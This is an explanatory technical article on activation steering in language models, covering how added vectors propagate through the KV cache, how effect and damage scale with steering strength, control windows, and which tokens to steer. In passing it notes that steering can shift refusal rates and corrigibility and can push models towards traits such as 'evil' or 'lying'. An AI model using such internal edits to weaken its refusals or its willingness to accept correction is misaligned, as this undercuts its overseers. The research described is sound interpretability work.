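# Activation steering in long generations: strength, duration and delayed effects

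## How activation steering acts on text generated one token at a time

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the model's internal activations while it runs, usually by adding a vector to them. The weights and the prompt stay the same. Researchers have used steering to make chat models more or less flattering to the user, to change how often they refuse requests, and to shift text towards a topic or mood. The method in its present form dates from 2023, and many early experiments looked at outputs of only a sentence or two, or a single answer letter. Long outputs are harder to reason about because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes input for the next.

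### From one token to the next

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model, a transformer, turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes that vector up through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta that appears in many steering experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The running vector for each token is its residual stream. A layer does not replace the stream; it computes something from it and adds the result. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write what one layer does to token i as two additions:

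h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attn(h₁, …, hᵢ)

new hᵢ = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

The MLP, a small network inside the layer, processes each token's stream separately. Only attention moves information between tokens, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's stream into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

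In attention, the model computes three smaller vectors from each token's stream, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, gives each token a weight proportional to exp(query · key / √d), where d is the number of entries in the key, and takes the weighted average of the values. A token's key therefore affects how much attention the token receives, and its value determines what the token contributes.

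A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache, since they do not change once computed. As Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) explain in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, this saves the model from reprocessing the whole text at every step. When the model processes later tokens, it can access the earlier text only through the cache. Normally the text fully determines the cache's contents, but under steering they also depend on the steering applied to earlier tokens, which causes much of steering's odd behavior in long outputs.

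### The edit, and where the vector comes from

The basic edit is one line, here in the notation of Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*:

h ← h + αv

Here h is the residual stream of one token at one layer, v is the steering vector, and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the opposite way. We might expect such simple arithmetic to work because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a high-level concept as a direction in its activation space. Moving h along that direction should then strengthen or weaken the concept.

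The commonest way to find v is the difference of means: average the activations on examples with a trait, average them on examples without it, and subtract. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their examples from two-option questions. One such question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and the options are (A) yes and (B) no. They ran the model on the question twice, once ending in each letter, and recorded the activations at the letter:

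v = average over pairs of [activation with the trait's answer − activation with the opposite answer]

The two members of a pair differ only in the letter, so whatever the question contributes cancels out. Averaging over hundreds of pairs removes much of the remaining noise, which can lower the model's performance. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3 70B at strength 2 and measured its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The score fell by 60% with a vector from a single pair and by 8.4% with one from 89 pairs. They saw little further gain beyond roughly 80 to 100 pairs. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compares methods for building v, and the plain mean difference did best on most datasets.

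A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers another source of directions, and one that needs no labelled pairs. It is a separate network, trained to rewrite an activation h as a much longer list z in which most entries are inactive, and then to rebuild h from that list. In the form that *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) uses:

z = σ(hW_enc + b_enc), rebuilt h = zW_dec + b_dec

Each entry of z is one SAE latent, which ideally stands for something a person can name. Row j of W_dec is the direction of latent j, d_j, and steering adds α·d_j to the residual stream. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses a variant that clamps the latent to a fixed value instead of adding a fixed amount.

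*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes latents that respond to a pattern in the input from latents that have an understandable effect on the output, and reports that few latents do both well. For example, a latent that activates on text about weddings may be poor at making the model write about them. Discarding the latents with little effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold.

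### Three routes from an edit to later text

Suppose a 32-layer model has processed a prompt and is about to write its answer. Steering adds αv only once, to the output of layer 13 at the last prompt token.

Layers 14 to 32 process the altered residual stream, which changes the probabilities for the next token. This direct effect applies to a single prediction.

The same layers also compute that prompt token's keys and values from the altered stream. These go into the cache, where every later token will attend to them. Layers 1 to 13 store the same keys and values as they would without steering. The altered cache is a second route by which steering can affect later tokens, and a reader can't see it in the text.

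If steering is strong enough to change which token the model outputs, the new token becomes part of the text. It enters at the bottom layer like any other token, and the model continues from it. Only this influence, carried by the text itself, would remain if someone copied the text into a new session.

When steering stops, the direct push ends at once, but the altered cache and the text already written remain. When steering stays on, every new token renews all three effects. It is chosen under the influence of earlier tokens, gets its own push, and leaves its own altered entries in the cache. Belitsky and colleagues describe the effects as spreading vertically, up through the layers, and horizontally, along to later tokens. They argue that small edits can compound this way until they degrade the text.

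Zhu and Zhu give an example of a single edit. The prompt asks for steps to synthesise isotonitazene, a potent opioid, and they steered only its final token towards refusal. The model wrote "Sorry" and then a full refusal, with no further intervention. The word itself may have led to the rest of the refusal, since an answer that opens with "Sorry" has few other natural continuations. The altered keys and values may also have contributed, because they were still in the cache while the model wrote the rest. The example cannot separate these two explanations, and Zhu and Zhu leave the question open.

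Other experiments isolate one of the routes. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) applies steering just before the output layer. No attention layer comes after that point, so the vector affects only the steered token's own prediction and never enters the cache. Belitsky and colleagues instead edited only the cache. To get small models to reason step by step, they changed the stored keys and values of a single prompt token once, across all layers, before generation began. Llama 3.2 3B rose from 74.3% to 79.3% correct on the science questions in ARC-Challenge but fell from 68.5% to 67.2% on grade-school arithmetic problems. The gains were inconsistent, but the results show that changing the cache alone can affect the text that follows.

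In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) most clearly separate steering from its later effect. They had a model write short passages about two places with meaningless names such as "Zone K7". They steered the model along a direction for positive or negative feeling while it dealt with one zone, and left steering off for the other. Then, with steering off, they asked the model which zone it would continue in. The more positive the steering had been, the more likely the model was to choose the steered zone.

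Feeding the same transcript through the model again without steering, which rebuilds a clean cache, reduced the zone's advantage but did not eliminate it. Both the words and something in the original cache therefore contributed to the advantage. In a second version, the model wrote every passage unsteered, and steering acted only while the model reprocessed the finished text. The choice still varied with the steering dose, even though the visible words were identical in all conditions. This result was robust in five of seven models, and random directions of equal length had a much smaller effect.

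This shows that the cache can carry a steered signal without help from the text. But the test covered only one forced choice, so it is weak evidence of how much the cache and the text each contribute over a thousand tokens of free writing. It is also unclear which part of the cache carries the signal. For refusal, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that freezing the attention pattern, so that steering could not change where attention goes, reduced performance by only 8.83%, which suggests that the values carry the signal. Berg and Kaiser separated keys from values in a similar way for their feeling direction and found no consistent pattern.

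### The original activation addition method

The method that gave the field its name relied on the cache more than most later methods do. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran the model on a single pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer. They multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the activations at the first tokens of the user's prompt, in the same layer. The model then generated the continuation.

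For the prompt "I hate you because", the unsteered model wrote "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen." With the love-minus-hate vector, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

The vector was shorter than the prompt and was added at its start. The model predicted the first new word at the last prompt token, "because", which was not edited. The edit therefore affected the continuation only indirectly, first through attention to the altered opening tokens and then also through the words already generated. Turner and colleagues found that editing later prompt tokens steered more strongly, but that editing the very last one reliably broke the syntax. This is in tension with the refusal example above, where Zhu and Zhu steered the last prompt token, though with a different model and a different kind of vector.

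The method could be very effective over short stretches of text. With a vector for weddings applied at the best layer, more than 90% of completions from GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without it. The method was also unreliable. A vector made from "Love" minus an empty prompt did not work where "Love" minus "Hate" did, and the showcase completions were the best of three. Panickssery and colleagues replaced the single pair of prompts with many pairs, and moved the edit from the start of the prompt to every token after the prompt.

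### Strength, position and duration

The strength of steering is the coefficient α, its position is the choice of which tokens receive the edit, and its duration is the number of successive tokens over which it stays on. Two studies can report the same α for the same vector and still apply very different amounts of steering, if one edits a single prompt token and the other edits every token of a 500-word answer.

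Values of α are also hard to compare between models, because their residual streams differ in size. Relative strength accounts for this by giving the length of the added vector as a fraction of the stream's length. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that as α increases, the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and then falls. Duration can be as short as one token, as in prefix steering, which edits a brief span starting at the last prompt token and then stops.

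A change in one setting can offset a change in another, but equal changes don't necessarily cancel out. When Berg and Kaiser held total strength fixed, concentrating it in a single exposure tended to change the later choice more than spreading it over several.

### How studies score a steered model

A study needs at least two numbers, one for how far the behaviour moved and one for what the move cost.

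The cheapest behaviour score uses a two-option question. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, takes the model's raw scores for the two answers, z₊ for the one that shows the behaviour and z₋ for its opposite, and computes

e^z₊ / (e^z₊ + e^z₋)

which is the probability of the behaviour's answer when only those two are allowed. The effect of steering is the change in the average. For free text, a second language model usually acts as judge. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10 for the target behaviour; Raj used a 0 to 4 scale and hid from the judge which answers came from a steered model.

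Studies need to score text quality separately from the steered behaviour, because incoherent text that stays on topic would otherwise count as a success. Hao and colleagues had their judge rate behaviour and coherence separately, then multiplied the two scores. Turner and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is high when a language model gives the text a low probability. They measured relevance by the similarity between prompt and continuation. To measure task accuracy, studies run standard benchmarks with steering on, most often MMLU and sometimes GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems that the model has to work through in writing.

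Many of these tests stop after one token. A multiple-choice question measures the direct effect of steering and the effect of the prompt's altered keys and values, but the model never continues from a token it generated under steering. The test therefore can't show whether errors compound, a behaviour appears late, or the model gradually returns to its unsteered behaviour.

The gap shows up in practice. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024), steering made a model more corrigible, that is, more willing to accept correction, when it picked between options, and failed to do so when it answered in its own words. Panickssery and colleagues had reported that their vectors carried over to free text for all seven behaviours they tried, so the failure is not universal. Raj chose steering settings on multiple-choice data for four models and then had the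 models write. The judge's average scores were:

| Behaviour | Steered against | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy behaved as the multiple-choice results predicted. Steering against hallucination produced as much of it as steering towards it.

Multiple-choice tests can also miss losses in accuracy that appear when the model writes longer answers. Raj had picked settings meant to lose no more than three percentage points on MMLU and two other multiple-choice benchmarks. On GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution, the same settings lowered accuracy by 10.2 points on average. The size of that loss is uncertain because the test used only 64 questions and just 14 of the 56 conditions individually showed a clear drop. In 12 of 288 sets of matched responses,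 all from Llama 3.1 8B, at least one response was still unfinished at 4,096 tokens, so Raj had to exclude those sets from the judge's evaluation.

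## How the effect and the damage grow with steering strength

People who use activation steering usually find a strength, α, by trial and error. If α is too small, the behaviour doesn't change, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out mathematically what happens in between. They proved most of their results for a heavily simplified language model, then compared them with measurements on eleven real ones.

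### A simplified model of steering

In the simplified model, every token belongs to exactly one concept. For example, in a vocabulary of nine characters, a, b and c could form one concept, A, B and C a second, and three Greek letters a third. Each context contains tokens from only one concept. The probability that token z comes next depends only on whether z belongs to that concept, and is higher if it does.

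The model gives each context its own vector h, which training can set to any value, and a matrix W converts h into one score per token. A softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum to produce probabilities. The model has no layers or attention. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, so that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data exactly. They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words.

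These assumptions give an exact formula for the effect of steering. Since W is linear, replacing h with h + αv changes every token's score in proportion to α:

steered p(z) = p(z)·e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·e^(αM(z′))

Here v is a difference of means. M(z), which measures how strongly v favours token z, is the average log-probability of z in the positive example contexts minus its average in the negative ones. In this model, M is positive for every token of the target concept and zero or negative for all other tokens.

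Suppose we steer towards joy and only four next tokens are possible. The formula gives these probabilities, in per cent:

| α | "ecstatic" (M = 2) | "happy" (M = 1) | "quiet" (M = −0.5) | "angry" (M = −2) | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 15.0 | 80.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 13.1 | 23.2 | 58.4 | 18.5 |
| 1 | 19.3 | 28.5 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 47.8 |
| 1.5 | 40.9 | 36.5 | 14.4 | 8.1 | 77.4 |
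| 2 | 59.9 | 32.4 | 6.1 | 1.6 | 92.3 |
| 3 | 82.8 | 16.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 99.3 |

"Happy" is a joy word, but its probability peaks near α = 1.5 and then declines. A token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. As α grows, probability moves to tokens with high M, so this average rises and exceeds the M of more tokens, which then start to lose probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that every token's probability peaks once, except for tokens with the highest or lowest M. They also prove that tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it. "Quiet" rises at first because "angry" is losing probability.

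The last column, the total probability of the target concept, has a different shape. It never declines, but rises along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off as it approaches its maximum. If all of a concept's tokens have the lowest M, its probability declines throughout. For a concept in the middle of the ranking, the probability approaches zero at large α under the formula, although the paper's text describes a return to the unsteered value.

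Together, the two patterns suggest a useful middle range of α. At α = 1.5 in the example, joy words are likely, and the probability is still spread across several of them. At α = 3, a single word has 83% of the probability, which leaves little for the other words a text needs. The position of each peak also depends on the context, so the best α can differ between prompts.

### The cost near zero and at the extreme

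Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure the damage by cross-entropy, the loss that language models minimise in training. It is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next in real text. For small α they prove that

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ · V · α²

where V is the variance of M among the tokens the model would normally predict, averaged over contexts. The formula has no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already sits at the minimum of its loss, where a small move in any direction costs almost nothing. V can't be negative, so steering in either direction makes average prediction worse.

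When α is near zero, the formula for steered probabilities makes the target concept's probability rise in proportion to α. Halving a small α therefore gives up about half of the effect but removes about three quarters of the damage, which favors weak steering where a weak effect is enough. The result about damage concerns average loss over all the training text, so it doesn't rule out an improvement on some particular task.

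The square law holds only when α is near zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analyse very large α, in a real transformer with all its layers. A transformer normalises the residual stream to a standard size just before computing the output probabilities. When α is enormous, αv is much larger than everything else in the stream, so only the direction of v remains after normalisation. The model then gives the same next-token probabilities whatever the prompt was, and the loss levels off.

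### Tests on eleven models

The eleven models ranged from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered them towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, depression, lying, mathematics and sycophancy. For most experiments they built each vector from 500 texts that expressed the concept and 500 that the model wrote from an empty prompt. They added the vector at every position of the prompt.

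Individual tokens behaved much as the theory predicts. At middle layers, most of the tracked tokens rose in probability to a peak and then fell as α increased, while a few kept rising. By α = 200, the most likely tokens included "murderous" and "destruction" under "evil" steering, and "happiness" and "ecstatic" under "joy" steering. The theory was less accurate about which tokens would dominate at large α. These were generally the tokens with the most extreme M only when steering acted on the last layer.

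Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, matched the theory best. It followed a U-shaped curve around α = 0 in every model and levelled off at large α. MMLU scores fell as steering towards "evil" grew stronger.

The predicted S-shaped curve for whole concepts held less reliably. At each strength, the team sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether the concept was present. The team describes the prediction as true more often than not. Steering at early layers gave erratic curves, Llama 2 was less consistent than other models, and "lying" gave messier curves than "joy". In some cases the most likely token at a given strength was a full stop or a dash, so the concept faded from the text even as α increased.

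When the team steered Gemma 3 1B towards "evil", the score rose, dipped and rose again. This deviation came from the judge, which produced the early rise by counting texts with words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter judging prompt, with examples of what not to count, removed most of the false peak.

### Why a shift can stay invisible

The theory describes probabilities, but experimenters usually see only sampled text. If steering raises the chance that a completion shows the concept a hundredfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a sample of 384 completions will still probably contain no example of it. The measured curve therefore stays flat until the concept is common enough to appear in samples, then seems to rise suddenly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest this may explain why earlier experiments found some concepts unaffected by steering.

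Always choosing the most likely token hides even more of the effect. In the joy example, the model would write "angry" at every α up to almost exactly 1, even though the combined probability of the joy words had by then risen from 5% to nearly 48%. A slightly higher α would switch the output to "happy", so a smooth change in the probabilities can look like a threshold in the text.

A steering strength that seems to do nothing in a short test can have a visible effect in a long answer. If steering gives a word a 0.1% chance at each token, the word will rarely appear in a one-sentence answer. Over 1,000 tokens, it has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, if the chances are independent. Once it appears, it is part of the context, and the model may build on it.

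### Relative strength

Residual stream vectors differ in length between models, and also between layers, because each layer adds its output to the stream. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports that the length increases exponentially with depth in every model tested, at rates that differ even within one model family. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that the length also grows with model size. As *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out, the same α can therefore be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another.

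In symbols, relative strength is

g = α‖v‖ / ‖h‖

where ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. If the stream has length 100 and the steering vector has length 5, then α = 10 adds a vector of length 50, and g = 0.5.

We can also convert g into an angle. Suppose v is orthogonal (at right angles) to h. The original stream and the added vector are then the two short sides of a right triangle, and the steered stream is its long side, with length √(‖h‖² + α²‖v‖²). The cosine of the angle θ between the steered stream and v is the added length divided by that total:

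cos θ = α‖v‖ / √(‖h‖² + α²‖v‖²) = g / √(1 + g²)

A cosine of 0 means that the stream has no component along v, and 1 means that it points entirely along v. In the example, α = 10 gives a cosine of 50/111.8, or 0.45. Raising α to 30 gives g = 1.5 and a cosine of 0.83. Tripling α less than doubles the cosine because the curve flattens as the stream approaches the direction of v.

The cosine is useful because each layer normalises the stream before processing it, which discards most of the information about length. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested whether concepts are encoded in an activation's direction or its length. They trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the activations of seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Classifiers given only the direction did almost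 as well as those given the full activation, while those given only the length did little better than chance.

Steering vectors are not always orthogonal to the stream, particularly if the text already shows some of the trait. With a starting cosine c₀, the formula becomes (c₀ + g) / √(1 + 2c₀g + g²). At g = 0.5, a token that starts at c₀ = 0.3 ends at 0.64, and one that starts at −0.3 ends at 0.21. The length of the stream also varies between tokens, especially in Google's Gemma models. A single α therefore turns some tokens much further than others, even within one sentence.

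Studies handle this in different ways, so we need to know which method each one used before comparing their numbers. Raj divides by the average stream length at the layer, so g describes a typical token. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* scales the vector in proportion to each token's own stream length, so every token gets the same g. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) gives every steering vector the length of the average activation. Activations that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so α = 1 on that scale can mean a g below 1.

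The length of the residual stream vector still affects the quality of the text. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated the stream at every token to a cosine of 0.7 with the steering vector, and either kept its original length or made it 20% longer. Lengthening it reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and hardly changed the effect on the target behaviour. They suggest that a strongly steered stream of fixed length has too little room left for other information. Another possible reason is that later layers add their output to the unnormalised stream, so its length affects how much those additions change its direction.

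### The control window

A vector may start to change the behaviour only at a strength that has already ruined the text. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) states that coherent control exists only if the behaviour changes at a lower cosine than the one at which the text collapses. The range between these two cosines is the control window.

Liu tested the rule on single neurons in the MLP. Each neuron writes to the residual stream along one fixed direction, so forcing it on is steering with that direction as v. In six model architectures, the measured cosine matched g/√(1 + g²) to two decimal places at every strength.

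When steered with one particular neuron, Llama 3.1 8B answers prompts of the form "a + b =" correctly at low strength, but begins to multiply instead of add at a cosine of about 0.3. Its text collapses near 0.84. A neuron in Qwen3 4B switches answers from English to Chinese at 0.32, and the text again collapses near 0.84. Both windows correspond to g from roughly 0.3 to 1.5, which would put the useful range of α between about 6 and 31 with the lengths in the earlier example. For each of the two neurons, ten random neurons from the same layer had no such effect at any strength.

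To find the point of collapse, Liu steered 24 random neurons per model and looked for the strength at which the output became highly repetitive. The averages were:

| Model | g at collapse | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 1.37 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.43 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.62 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.79 | 0.87 |
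| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Gemma collapses at about a fifth of the relative strength that the other models can tolerate. Liu attributes this to a residual stream whose length comes almost entirely from one dimension. Suppose a stream of length 100 has 98 in a single coordinate. The other coordinates then have a combined length of only 20, so a steering vector of length 31 can overwhelm them even though it is less than a third of the total length. If arithmetic or language switching needed a cosine of 0.3 in Gemma too, the behaviour would change at about the same strength that made the text incoherent.

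As Liu admits, the rule is close to a definition, since "coherent control" already means that the behaviour changes before the text breaks. The rule is informative only if we can predict the two limits in advance. Liu therefore forecast the results for fifteen held-out neurons in five models. The predicted collapse points were off by an average of 0.14 in cosine, and by about 0.07 for neurons outside the last fifth of the layers. Liu also forecast whether control was possible at all, and was right for 11 of the 15 neurons. Always answering "yes" would have been right for 10, so this part of the test is very weak evidence. The strength at which a behaviour changes still has to be measured, and it can depend on how many tokens the model has written.

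Liu expects the same rule to hold for ordinary steering vectors but leaves testing this to future work. This is plausible because the geometry is the same for any added vector. But traits such as optimism come in degrees and may have no sharp starting point, unlike the all-or-nothing switch from addition to multiplication. A difference-of-means vector may also damage text at a different value of g than a random neuron's direction does.

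Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect support in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They added difference-of-means vectors for 67 behaviours at every token and, for each behaviour, looked for the widest range of strengths that left the text intact. In units scaled to each layer, the limits were between ±0.008 and ±0.06 for Gemma 3 4B, between ±0.02 and ±0.1 for Gemma 3 12B, and between ±0.3 and ±0.8 for Qwen2.5 7B. Their test of damage differs from Liu's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but Gemma was again far more fragile. Within these ranges, behaviour scores changed almost linearly with α.

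### When stronger steering weakens the trait

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the answers separately for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question. The trait score typically followed an inverted U, peaking at a low or moderate coefficient. This differs from the S-shaped curve, in which stronger steering never reduces the target concept. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and were close to zero at the largest coefficients.

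The two findings are compatible, mainly because they rest on different measures. In the theory, a model that repeats "ecstatic" forever expresses the maximum joy. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a judge that was nearly as lenient, since it accepted a single related word, even in a sentence that made no sense. Bas and Novak gave their judge a separate rubric for each trait. A judge can hardly detect conscientiousness or Marie Curie's manner in a string of fragments, so the score falls when the text breaks down.

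*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steers a model towards seven types of question and scores the output's match with the intended type separately from its fluency and format. The match kept improving with α for every type, while fluency declined at high α. If a study's trait score depends partly on whether the text makes sense, these two trends make the score rise and then fall as α increases.

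The inverted U can also reflect a real loss of the trait. In some of the tests on eleven models, for example, punctuation displaced the concept words. The inverted U is more useful in practice, because a user wants a readable answer that shows the trait. The S-shaped curve better shows how the probabilities change before the text breaks down.

Scores peaked at different strengths for different behaviours. In the sweep over coefficients, simple style features and personas such as pirates reached the highest scores, at modest strengths. Personality traits and harmful tendencies peaked lower and declined sooner, while a few style features kept improving with stronger steering. But average scores elsewhere in the paper were much higher for personality traits (90.8) than for personas (67.1), so the ranking is uncertain. Imitations of public figures scored lowest in both comparisons, with an average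 of 51.4.

Bas and Novak also found almost no correlation (−0.05) across the 50 behaviours between how well a vector works and the distance between the positive and negative activations. The amount of data seemed to matter more. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples could be used at higher coefficients before quality collapsed. These results come from one model, one layer and one judge. The strengths are also raw coefficients, so differences in vector length may explain some of the differences between behaviours.

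### Choosing a strength

This makes a single recommended α unlikely, but it narrows the search. Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose first increasing α until the model clearly degenerates, for example because a few tokens take nearly all the probability or the output no longer depends on the prompt. They then propose choosing the strength below that point that brings out the concept most while keeping the rise in cross-entropy within a chosen limit.

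Raj applied a stricter version to four models and seven behaviours, steering each behaviour up and down. The budget was a loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three multiple-choice benchmarks. A strength qualified only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval stayed within the budget on all three, and the rule picked the qualifying strength with the largest effect. Raj then fixed that choice and tested it on new questions:

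| Allowed loss | Cases with a usable strength (of 56) | Still within budget and effective on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The average effect on behaviour was almost the same on the new questions (a gain of 0.124) as on the selection data (0.125). The limit on damage was much harder to keep. Part of the poor result with a 1-point limit may be sampling noise, since each benchmark had only 1,200 to 1,500 new questions. Raising the limit from 1 to 3 points made far more settings usable, and raising it to 5 added little.

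Keeping within a budget on one measure does not prevent damage on others. At the settings chosen for a 3-point loss, perplexity on Wikipedia text still rose by 6.6% on average, and it rose more where g was larger. Ong and colleagues set their limit on the generated text. They accept a strength only if, for every sampled output, the unsteered model's perplexity rises by no more than 20% and the text is not too repetitive. This rule suits long answers better than a limit on a multiple-choice score, because it can catch damage that builds up as the model writes.

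Other methods let the strength vary from token to token, which fits the finding that the best α depends on the context. *One Token Can Be Enough* describes two of them. Dynamic Activation Composition briefly applies strong steering at each step, compares the next-token probabilities with and without it, and steers weakly if they barely differ. Adaptive Activation Steering uses a classifier on the activations and steers harder when the desired trait scores low. A simpler option is to fix the cosine and calculate α for each token. For a vector orthogonal to the stream, reversing the earlier formula gives

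α = (‖h‖ / ‖v‖) · cos θ / √(1 − cos² θ)

With the lengths from the example, a target cosine of 0.5 requires α = 11.5. A token whose residual stream vector is twice as long would need α = 23.

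## Which tokens are steered

The strength a model can tolerate also depends on which tokens receive the vector. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, measured this for four common choices. They steered Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B with difference-of-means vectors for concepts such as C++ syntax, and let the models write up to 32 tokens. For each choice they looked for the smallest α at which most outputs began to break down:

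| Tokens steered | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

### Why the same α is a different dose

For Gemma, an α of 10 is well within the limit when only the last prompt token is steered, but twice the limit when the whole prompt is steered. Steering the last prompt token alters that token's cache entries and the prediction of the first new word. Steering the whole prompt alters nearly all the information about the question available to later tokens. Steering the output leaves the prompt's cache entries unchanged but adds altered entries with every new token, and in a dialogue these carry over into later turns.

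Methods described as output steering can also differ in whether they affect the first new word. The model predicts that word at the last prompt token, so editing only generated tokens doesn't change it. Some studies that steer "during generation" start at the last prompt token instead, as does the prefix steering of Zhu and Zhu.

The limits on α still differ widely when multiplied by the number of steered tokens, so the total alone doesn't determine the damage. For example, if Gemma has a prompt of 20 tokens and writes 32, the total at the limit is 50 for the last prompt token, 100 for the whole prompt, 156 for all tokens and 1,600 for the output tokens.

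The model tolerates strong output steering, probably because every new token can still attend to a clean prompt. When steering covers the prompt, the model has no unaltered copy of the question. Gao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their outputs were short. Altered entries accumulate as the answer grows, so the limit for output steering could be much lower over 1,000 tokens.

These limits hold for a majority of prompts, but individual prompts vary. Gao and colleagues split each steering vector into a part that points in the direction a particular prompt's activation needs to move and a perpendicular remainder. Shrinking the remainder delayed both the concept's appearance and the breakdown. Prompts that needed similar directions did not respond at similar strengths (the correlation in Gemma was −0.03). The right α for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the right α for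 another, even with the positions fixed.

### Moving the edit one token at a time

Grammar makes the effect of position easy to see, because the tense of a sentence often depends on a single word. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards the past tense and moved the edit from token to token. In one task, the prompt gave examples of sentences copied word for word, and the model had to copy "It is snowing." In the other, the examples changed past into present, and the model had to convert "It was snowing." Without steering, it wrote "It is snowing." both times. With steering, it wrote:

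| Token steered | Copying task | Tense-changing task |
|---|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Last prompt token | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Generated token before the verb | It was snowing. | It was snowing. |
| Generated verb tokens | It is snowing. | It is snowing. |
| Newest token at every step | It was a day | It was a year |

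The model uses the activation at each token to predict the next one. At "It", the model is about to predict "is" or "was", so steering towards the past changes the verb. At "is", the verb is already set, and steering can affect only the words that follow. Steering at every step also produced "was", but it continued after the verb and disrupted the rest of the sentence.

Editing the verb in the prompt works differently, because it alters the stored sentence that the model is copying. Steering only the last token of the verb was not enough. Klerings and colleagues suggest that prompt edits failed in the tense-changing task because it needs more complex grammatical reasoning. For this example, a simpler explanation may be that the sentence in the prompt was already in the past tense, so steering it further toward the past did not change what the model had to do.

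Steering the last prompt token had no visible effect in the tense example, although it was enough to produce a refusal in the isotonitazene example. The model predicts the first new word at that token, and a refusal can begin with that word. In the tense example, the first word is "It" in either tense, so the tense depends on a later word. The best position to steer may therefore be just before the word that determines the behaviour, if we can tell where that word will come.

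This comparison covered only two tenses and three sentences per task. In larger tests, Klerings and colleagues steered the newest token at every step and searched for the best layer and strength. They counted an output as a success if it had the target grammar, contained a verb and was not too repetitive. When the models could write any sentence, the success rate for tense was 94% in Llama and 96% in Qwen 2.5 7B. For aspect, such as "is driving" rather than "has driven", the rates were 66% and 51%. When the examples in the prompt called for a different form, success ranged from 18% to 73%.

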